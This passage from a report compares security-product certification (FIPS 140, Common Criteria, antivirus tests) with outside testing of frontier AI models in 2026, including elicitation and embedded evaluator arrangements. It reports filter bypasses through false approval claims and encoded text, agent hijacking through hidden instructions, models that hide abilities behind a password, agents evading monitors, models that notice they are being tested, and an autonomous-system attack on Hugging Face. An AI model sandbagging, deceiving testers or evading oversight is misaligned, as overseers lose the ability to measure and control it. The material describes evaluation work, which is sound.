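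It is easier to understand how the evaluators missed this flaw than how others missed the paperclip. Roche's project took two years, with long breaks, and at one point he gave it up. He made progress by studying a similar card that let him load keys he already knew. In 2020, other researchers wrote that the extended Euclidean algorithm was considered safe because nobody had published an attack of this kind on it. An evaluator who started from known attacks would have had little reason to spend months on the algorithm.

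But Roche noticed a visible clue early on. The calculation didn't always take the same time, which surprised him in such a sensitive operation. The 80 evaluations also covered successive versions of related chips, so they weren't 80 fresh attempts to find the problem. An evaluator who sees that code has already passed several times may well concentrate on what has changed.

Janovsky and colleagues mention two more attacks, Minerva and TPM-Fail, that recovered private keys from products with high assurance levels.

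### Fixed keys in random number generators

Unlike EUCLEAK, the next flaw involved a weakness that experts had known about for years. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't predict. One approved way for FIPS 140 products to generate them, called ANSI X9.31, starts from the current time *T*, a secret state *V* and a secret key *K* that never changes. Each round has three steps:

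1. *I* = E_K(*T*)
2. *R* = E_K(*I* ⊕ *V*)
3. new *V* = E_K(*R* ⊕ *I*)

E_K means "encrypt with key *K*", ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and *R* is the random output. Security depends entirely on *K*. An attacker who knows *K*, sees one output and guesses the time can calculate *I* and then the new *V*. If the next output confirms the guess, the attacker can predict every number the device generates from then on.

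Cryptographers pointed out this danger in 1998. Yet neither FIPS 140-2 nor NIST's description of the generator specified how a vendor should create *K*. Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018), in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, wondered whether some vendors had simply written one key into their software. They read the public security policies of products from 288 vendors with FIPS certificates for this generator:

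| What the vendor's documents stated about the key | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 |
| A method that the researchers considered safe | 149 |
| A fixed key, such as one "hard-coded in the module" | 12 |

The 12 are only potential failures. One vendor replied that its fixed key was for self-tests, and another kept the key in tamper-protected memory, where an attacker would struggle to reach it. The researchers could examine the software of only one of the 12, Fortinet, which makes firewalls and other network equipment.

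Fortinet's policy stated that the key was "generated external to the module", but both copies of the software that the researchers took apart contained the same key, a sample value from NIST's test documents. With this key, they could work out a device's secret state in under a second and decrypt a private network connection in seconds. They found more than 25,000 vulnerable devices on the public internet. Fortinet released the affected version of its system in February 2009 and fixed it in November 2016, after the researchers reported the problem. Green described the attack in *Attack of the week* (2017).

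NIST's algorithm test could not have caught the fixed key, because a generator with a fixed key still gives the correct output for every input. No one could have found it by using the device from outside, either. But a reviewer could have found at least some of the 12 cases by reading the security policies, as the researchers did, and asking where the key came from. The evaluation did not require anyone to ask this.

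### Encrypted USB drives

Some of the flaws that passed evaluation were also simple. Around 2010, several encrypted USB drives with FIPS 140-2 certificates unlocked whenever a computer sent them a certain string of characters, which was the same for every drive of that type.

At the end of 2009, the German security company SySS found that certified USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim could be unlocked without the correct password, according to its *Programmed Insecurity*. The drives used a strong encryption method with 256-bit keys. As *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (2010) explains, the owner typed a password into a Windows program, which did some calculations and then sent the drive a string that unlocked it. That string didn't depend on the password, so SySS wrote a small program that made the Windows software send it no matter what the user typed.

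Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that Kingston recalled three ranges of drives, while Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates. SC Magazine's *Flaw could allow attacker to decrypt protected USB drives* reports that SanDisk stressed the fault was in the program on the user's computer, not in the drive's hardware or built-in software. This might explain how the drives passed, if the evaluators examined only the drives, but it is less convincing as a defence, because the drive accepted the string without any proof that the user knew the password. As with the banking software on the IBM 4758, customers depended on the whole system, including the part outside the certified device.

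*Attacking Encrypted USB Keys The Hard(ware) Way* (Picod, 2017), a later study of other encrypted USB drives, still recommends certified products, partly because vendors have to disclose something about their encryption, which helps outsiders check it. But it also found that certification left many areas uncovered and that security varied greatly between drives.

### Dual EC DRBG: a suspect standard

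In all these cases, a better examination of the product might have revealed the flaw. It would not have helped with Dual EC DRBG, another NIST-approved random number generator, because the suspected flaw was in the standard itself.

Dual EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. In each round, it multiplies *Q* by a secret number *r* to produce its output, and multiplies *P* by the same *r* to get its next secret. If someone knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*, then

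*e*(*rQ*) = *rP*

That person can guess the few bits that the generator drops from its output, multiply the full output by *e* to get the next secret, and predict later output. Whoever chose *P* and *Q* could have chosen them so as to know *e*, which is practically impossible for anyone else to calculate.

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that Dual EC might have been designed with such a back door, though Cohney and colleagues note that outsiders cannot verify this. The design could certainly be abused. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper revealed that someone had altered its software to use different Dual EC constants, which probably let the intruder decrypt customers' private connections. NIST removed Dual EC from its recommendations in June 2015.

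A laboratory could confirm that a product used the official *P* and *Q*, but it couldn't tell whether anybody knew *e*. A product that followed the standard exactly would pass and still be exposed. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, a bug in the certified version of Dual EC happened to block the attack.

### What a clean result can support

Evaluators often have to interpret a test in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a product fails on a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* clean attempts in a row is

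(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

A tester who sees *n* clean attempts can ask how large *p* could be before such a run became very unlikely, say less than 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

| Clean attempts | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

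A product that gets through 300 test attempts without a failure may still fail once in every 100. A 1% failure rate could be good enough for a spam filter, but it gives an attacker who can try 100 times a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also applies only to attempts like the ones in the test. Someone who generated 300 keys on an Infineon chip and confirmed that each could encrypt and decrypt a message would have had 300 clean results, even though every key was weak. The calculation would show that keys rarely fail to work, but it wouldn't measure how hard they are to break. Attackers make this worse because they look for a method that works and then repeat it, rather than picking methods at random.

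Eighty evaluations missed the EUCLEAK flaw. If they had been independent, each would probably have had less than a 4% chance of finding it. But they were not independent, and the flaw is famous because so many evaluations missed it, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often evaluators miss flaws in general.

### Why an AI developer may prefer a low score

Most vendors want their products to score well, but an AI developer may want its model to score badly on tests for dangerous capabilities. If the model seems able to help someone make a biological weapon, the developer may have to add expensive safeguards or postpone the release.

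The developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, by asking the model each question only once, with no tools or careful instructions. The remedy is better elicitation, a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do. Weak elicitation can make a model look safer, much as tuning to a test makes an antivirus product look more effective.

No public evidence shows that a leading developer has deliberately held back in this way, and developers have reasons not to. They need to know what they are releasing, and some sell their models to security companies that want strong hacking skills. A low score can also come from an honest tester who is short of time or ideas, as a product evaluator may be.

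*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, lists several ways to get more out of a model. Testers can improve the wording of their requests, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar tasks, or get round its safeguards. They can also build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools, recover from errors and try again. The Institute, writing before February 2025, admitted that it was still far from being able to claim it could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

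### How much elicitation can change

Results on one hacking test varied widely. The test consists of exercises for school students, who have to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. Google DeepMind's researchers reported in early 2024 that their best model solved 29% of the exercises. That December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They used simple methods: better instructions, ordinary hacking tools and several attempts at each exercise. They also used different models, so these methods explain only part of the difference. But anyone who had relied on the first figure would have badly underestimated what publicly available AI could do by the end of the year.

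Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase a model's chance of success. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. This matters most for tasks like hacking, where an attacker can easily see which attempt worked, and much less for a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to check.

Extra effort by testers doesn't always reveal much more of what a model can do. In a 2024 experiment, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared versions of GPT-4 on tasks that required the model to act on its own. OpenAI's improvements after the model's initial training raised the success rate by 26 percentage points. METR's own improvements to the scaffolding added only 8 more, which could have been due to chance. An outside tester may therefore fall well short of what the developer could achieve with further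 training.

Further training can also uncover abilities that a model doesn't normally show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the request contained a password. Training on a small number of good answers was often enough to bring back the hidden ability without the password. This is encouraging for testers who suspect that a model is underperforming, but the researchers had hidden the ability themselves, by a method that may be easier to undo than one a capable model might develop. Also, few outside testers can retrain a leading developer's model.

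OpenAI used this approach on its own product in August 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss. Because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss as a hostile user would, to be as good as possible at biology and hacking tasks. They reported that it still performed worse than OpenAI's o3 model, which the company had placed below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI ran this test itself and wanted to release the model, but a low score after a determined effort to raise it is much better evidence than a low score from the unmodified model.

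Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if testers refine their instructions on the same tasks they later use for scoring. The AI Security Institute avoids this by using separate tasks for refinement and scoring. Unequal effort also makes models hard to compare, because a tester who spends three weeks on one model and three days on another can't tell whether the first is really more capable.

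### When testers run out of time

Good elicitation takes time, and outside testers often get little of it before a release. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before they came out in April 2025. It warned that its testing was short and used only simple scaffolding, and that more effort would probably produce higher scores. A score published under these conditions is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what the model can do.

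Sometimes the testers reach no conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a brief test by Apollo Research. Apollo saw no strong signs of bad behaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Because of this, Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. A reader who knew only that Apollo had tested the model and reported no serious problem would have wrongly concluded that the model had passed.

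The AI Security Institute's answer to tight deadlines was to test in stages:

| Stage | Methods | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks and some work by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Extensive work by experts, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

A worrying result at one stage leads to the next stage of testing. This reserves experts' time for the models that seem to need it, but it depends on the quick tests detecting signs of danger first. The Institute had low confidence that automated tests bring out a model's most advanced abilities, and it listed false negatives as an open problem. If a dangerous ability appears only after a week of careful elicitation, the quick tests may miss it, and the elicitation that would have revealed it won't take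 place.

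## What certification has been shown to improve

Evaluations that miss serious flaws may still catch many others. Outsiders rarely hear about the flaws that are caught, because the vendor usually fixes them before the scheme issues a certificate, and the laboratory's full report stays private. Much of the evidence that certification helps therefore comes from the schemes themselves.

A certificate is meant to help buyers decide which products to trust, but a certification scheme can fail at this and still improve the products. If a laboratory finds a flaw and the vendor repairs it, customers are safer even if they never see a certificate.

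### Flaws caught during validation

The clearest figures come from FIPS 140. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reports a NIST survey in which 80 of 164 cryptographic modules had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management. Almost all the products had errors in their documentation. Two handouts from 2011, NIST's *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* and NIST's *ITL's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*, give later figures:

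| Year | Modules with security flaws | Algorithms with security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 49% (80 of 164) | 27% (88 of 332) |
| 2011 | 61% | 8% |

The 2011 figures, which NIST collected from the laboratories every quarter, count the modules or algorithms in which a laboratory found security flaws that the vendor then corrected. They don't show how serious the flaws were or how many the laboratories missed. The fall in the share of flawed algorithms may mean that vendors became more careful, or that they learned what the tests would check.

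NIST concluded that without the programme, the US government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. This assumes that vendors wouldn't have found the flaws themselves. They would probably have found some, since a vendor has less reason to check its own work when it expects a laboratory to check it. But it is unlikely that they would have found them all, so the figures are good evidence that validation removes flaws, though much weaker evidence of how many attacks it prevents.

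The American Common Criteria scheme has published less. Its director, Jean Schaffer, said that testing removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products and led vendors to add or extend security features in about 40% (Yasin, 2004, *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria*). The scheme had approved every product it had evaluated. Careful testing can still produce a 100% pass rate, because vendors can repair a product until it passes, but buyers can't tell from a pass whether the product barely passed or passed easily.

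### The missing measurements

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked for evidence that the scheme worked. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) found that the scheme did not measure its own effectiveness. Officials told GAO that nearly every evaluation uncovered software flaws and that the average evaluation led to two or three fixes. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed products. But these were estimates and opinions from people inside the scheme. The scheme had not collected the laboratories' records because the laboratories had confidentiality agreements with vendors.

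GAO also noted that a vendor could deal with a flaw by removing the affected feature from the evaluation. The product could then pass with the flaw still in it.

GAO recommended that the scheme consider publishing total numbers of findings, flaws and fixes, without needing to identify vendors. The Defense Department agreed and said the scheme had been collecting such data since 2004, according to FCW's *GAO*. But GAO later closed the recommendation as "not implemented". The department had explained in 2007 that the scheme's staff, working on a tight budget, had concentrated on reorganising their reviews and setting up vendor fees.

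In another official review, *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*, Larsen, Burton and colleagues (2006) also couldn't get enough evidence to show that the scheme's benefits justified its costs. They attributed this to difficulty obtaining data, not to a lack of value in the scheme. They called the scheme useful and found no alternative that was measurably better.

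### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

Janovsky and colleagues used public records to compare 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly reported flaws and the products they affect. For each certificate, their software looked for a product in the database with the same vendor, the same main version number and a similar name. When they checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

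They found at least one vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (5%) and 274 of the archived ones (7%). These percentages may be too low, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database, and 362 of those (53%) had a vulnerability. Matching errors aside, the true share of certified products with publicly known flaws probably lies between 7% and 53%. The lower figure assumes that unmatched products have no known flaws, while the higher one leaves out products that may be missing from the database because nobody has reported a flaw in them.

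About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. Many were probably already in the product during the evaluation, but the dates can't show whether a competent evaluator should have found them. The other 41% were public before certification. Vendors may have patched some of these in the certified version, but the certification documents don't make this clear.

The study's main result concerns assurance levels. The researchers ranked products by EAL, then by the number and average severity of the vulnerabilities disclosed while each certificate was valid. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a higher level always went with a lower value, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. They also tested some of the individual requirements that make up the levels:

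| | Correlation with average severity | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Assurance Level | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| How much of the product the vendor tracks and controls | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| Depth of vulnerability analysis | −0.34 | −0.08 |
| Test coverage | −0.33 | −0.03 |

Products with higher levels therefore tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly fewer of them. The correlation with severity, −0.28, is modest. Its square is about 0.08, so level accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the severity rankings.

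Stricter evaluation may not be the reason the flaws were less severe. Vendors that aim for a high level may already be more careful, and their products may be simpler. Severity scores also depend partly on how an attacker can reach the product, so a flaw that requires physical access usually scores lower than one that attackers can exploit over the internet. Because the study compared certified products only with each other, it also can't show whether they are safer than uncertified ones. A stronger study would follow similar products over the same period, some that gained a certificate and some that didn't.

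The researchers also had to leave out smartcards, whose makers don't use the database as their main way of reporting flaws. They found only two distinct vulnerabilities for the whole category, affecting 23 certificates. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that smartcards make up 32% of all certificates and 72% of the active ones at EAL4 or above. The correlation therefore leaves out most of the products examined most closely.

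*Chain of trust*, a later study by the same group, traces how certified products depend on each other. In November 2023, the ten most widely used components affected 23% of all smartcards with valid certificates. An evaluator who catches a flaw in one of these components protects many products, but a missed flaw reaches just as many. For example, 77 other certified products depended on one Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw. The study also found that some vendors responded to a newly discovered vulnerability by narrowing what the certificate covered instead of fixing the flaw.

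More practically, public certification documents help people find out which products a new flaw affects. The researchers who broke the chip in Google's Titan security key spent half a day to a day searching for certified products with similar chips. With Janovsky and colleagues' software, the search took 15 minutes and found 15 more certificates that referred to the vulnerable encryption library.

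### Ivanti and the list of certified products

The most recent official assessment found serious problems with the American scheme's public list. *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), by the US Defense Department's inspector general, examines the certification of two products from the software company Ivanti. One of them, Connect Secure, is a virtual private network (VPN), which gives remote workers an encrypted connection to their organisation's network.

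The laboratory searched for known vulnerabilities in both products in October 2023. In January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two new ones that attackers were already exploiting, and it soon disclosed two more. On 6 February the laboratory searched again and repeated some tests with Ivanti's patches installed. Two days later Ivanti disclosed a fifth vulnerability and began replacing the patches, because attackers were still getting in. The scheme certified both products on 23 February. Its officials told the inspector general that they hadn't known about the fifth vulnerability or why Ivanti had replaced the patches.

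Ivanti had also chosen to have Connect Secure evaluated as a general network device, so the certificate didn't cover its main feature, the VPN. This was unusual, since more than 97% of the VPN products on the list had been evaluated against the VPN profile. But the list didn't clearly show which features the laboratory had tested, so agencies had to work that out from long technical documents.

Both products were still on the list in July 2025, 14 months after the inspector general warned the scheme. The scheme then removed the versions it had certified in 2024 but left on the list newer versions it had certified in June 2025.

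The scheme now requires vendors to choose a profile that covers the product's main feature, and requires laboratories to check the US cybersecurity agency's website for known vulnerabilities. It has also agreed to search for new vulnerabilities just before it certifies a product, and to list tested and untested features by February 2026.

The inspector general didn't measure whether evaluation improves products, and the laboratory may well have found other flaws in Ivanti's products that Ivanti then fixed. But agencies use the list of certified products to decide what to buy, and for 17 months it included products that the inspector general concluded should never have been certified.

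Even an up-to-date list leaves out much of what evaluators know. Patel describes a device that both accepts encrypted connections and starts its own. Testing how it accepts them is easy, because the evaluator controls the computer on the other end. Making the device start a connection under the right conditions can be much harder, so that part often gets less testing. The certificate doesn't record this difference in testing. Some buyers have responded by doing their own checks. In Nextgov's *DOD must fix product security evaluation process, officials say* (2008), a senior Defense Department official complains that the armed services too often analysed products again after certification.

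### Whether antivirus tests raised protection

Antivirus scores alone can't show that public tests made people safer. A product's score may rise because its vendor fixed a weakness or tuned the product to the test. The average score may also rise because weak products drop out.

Infection rates among ordinary users would be better evidence. Microsoft tried something similar in January 2013, after its antivirus product failed an AV-TEST certification. It checked the malware its product had missed against reports from customers' computers, and said that 94% of the missed samples hadn't affected its customers. Microsoft had an interest in that result, and could count only the infections it could see. Still, the comparison shows that a test score can be a poor measure of the risk users face.

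Independent researchers can measure infections too. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues, in Montreal, monitored the laptops of 50 people for four months in a study published in 2013. All the laptops had the same antivirus product, so the study couldn't compare vendors. A trial that did would have to be larger. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of computers infected under two products, the number needed in each group is about

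*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The trial would need about 430 computers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between infection rates of 10% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level.

Such a trial would show which product protects people better, but not whether public testing had improved either one. To find that out, researchers could compare infection rates among vendors' users before and after the vendors entered public tests, and check them against the rates for vendors that stayed out over the same period. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

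### AI faults that outside testers found

Outside testers have found faults in AI products that developers then fixed. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker could combine them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, take control of the computer it was using, and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

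Anthropic let the same body and Britain's AI Security Institute test the filters that stop its models from giving dangerous help. The testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a person had approved a request, and by encoding harmful text so that the filters didn't recognise it. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had fixed these weaknesses and that one of the encoding attacks had led it to redesign part of its safeguards.

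These cases are good evidence that outside testing can improve AI products, but they don't show how often it does. Developers chose to publicise them, and nobody publishes figures like NIST's for AI models, giving the number tested and the share that needed repairs.

A fix also gives the public little assurance if nobody checks it. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found a way to make OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answer every harmful hacking request in a set that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, but the institute couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. The institute already had an attack to try again, so it would have needed little more than access to the right version to do the check.

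## How outsiders test frontier AI models in 2026

Outsiders can often test only what the developer gives them, as the AI Security Institute found with GPT-5.5. For years that was usually a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of abilities such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. The groups used their own methods, but they tested only the model, not the company that trained it.

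Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the finished model covers too little and comes too late. A model can do harm inside the company before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by questioning the model alone. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose so early in development that a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the developer's offices, but its point about timing holds regardless.

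After details of the attack came out, the two companies promised outsiders much more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. Both companies have made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

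### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, which somewhat overstates their independence because a bank can't remove its examiners.

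Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

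METR does not take money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It lists foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a little from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. AI companies do give it large amounts of free computing on their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as tests.

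METR doesn't receive the kind of fee that gives a Common Criteria laboratory a reason to please its client, but it still isn't fully independent, because a developer that disliked a report could end the access METR needs to write the next one. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on the company "financially or operationally", and the operational part is hard for any embedded team to meet.

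The first results came out on 5 November. METR had asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which no test of a finished model could show. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI.

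METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The range is wide partly because the estimate depended on the comparison. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, while an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4.

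Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Under Common Criteria, a national body would review the private evidence, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR has a comparable duty to review it here. This matters because METR also says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

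METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. It reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, using a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This shows that METR's right to publish is more than a formality, though one partial disagreement doesn't prove that Anthropic would tolerate a much worse finding.

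Developers do not always redact this heavily. METR had run a shorter exercise between 16 February and 16 March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The autumn study dealt with how fast a company was improving its products, which is information competitors would value. The same tester may therefore face very different limits depending on the question.

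### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December 2026. Transluce's team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The team can also see selected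 internal tests, many records of earlier test and training runs, and safety cases, OpenAI's structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing, devices and workspace. The team has to ask for any further access, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

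Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. This lets people outside OpenAI's management see a bad result, though the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. This restriction could hide the most important findings, because much of the case for embedded testing concerns what models do before release. If Transluce's team found that an internal-only model could deceive OpenAI's tests, the committee should learn of it, but the public would not unless a released model did the same.

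Apollo has more people and more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, or about 100 person-weeks if they all work full-time. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims that Apollo will assess:

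- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A separate rule covers conversations with employees. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

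The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. It also lets the company delay the most useful kind of lead, since readers who see a refusal know that something is missing but not what.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It can sample checkpoints and read training records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes an earlier test, in which two METR researchers with deep access found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring in three weeks. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began, which no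 one could have discovered by testing a released model. OpenAI now monitors those runs.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug a training run. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that helps repair a training run is badly placed to judge it for the public. For the same reason, FIPS 140 laboratories are not allowed to test a module they designed.

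Critics told NPR that the programme falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may discourage employees from raising serious worries. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

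Transluce says its access in its own pilot is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but he welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

### Testing by governments

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models before release. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't need developers as customers. They can draw on government information about weapons and hacking that private testers can't lawfully see.

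Neither the American nor the British institute was set up as a licensing body. In August 2024 the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The British institute also relies on developers' cooperation. Later that year, the two jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement that the model was safe to release. Unlike a national body in Common Criteria, which can refuse a certificate, the institutes can only report their findings and cannot require the developer to act on them.

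Findings often reach the public through the developer's system card, where the developer chooses what to summarise. It is unknown how much a developer may redact from the institutes' own reports.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | The developer agrees to admit the institute |
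| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Fee unknown; OpenAI supplies tools and computing | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Taxpayers |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past records | Varies; often a model before release |
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first study | Four months | Six weeks | Days to several weeks in the British institute's staged plan |
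| Who may publish | METR | Apollo | Transluce, but only about released models | The institute, the developer or both |
| What the developer may hold back | Narrow redactions; right to delay unknown | Confidential evidence and unconfirmed remarks by staff; may request a delay | Non-public information; may request a delay | Unknown |

### Standards that testers and researchers propose

In most of these arrangements, the developer and the tester negotiate the terms privately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public rarely sees such contracts and that developers can strongly influence a test's timing, scope and publication. Several groups have therefore proposed common terms.

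The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, publishes AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Like AMTSO's standard for antivirus tests, it covers the conditions of a test more than the questions a tester should ask. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions at OpenAI, so readers can see where those conditions fall short.

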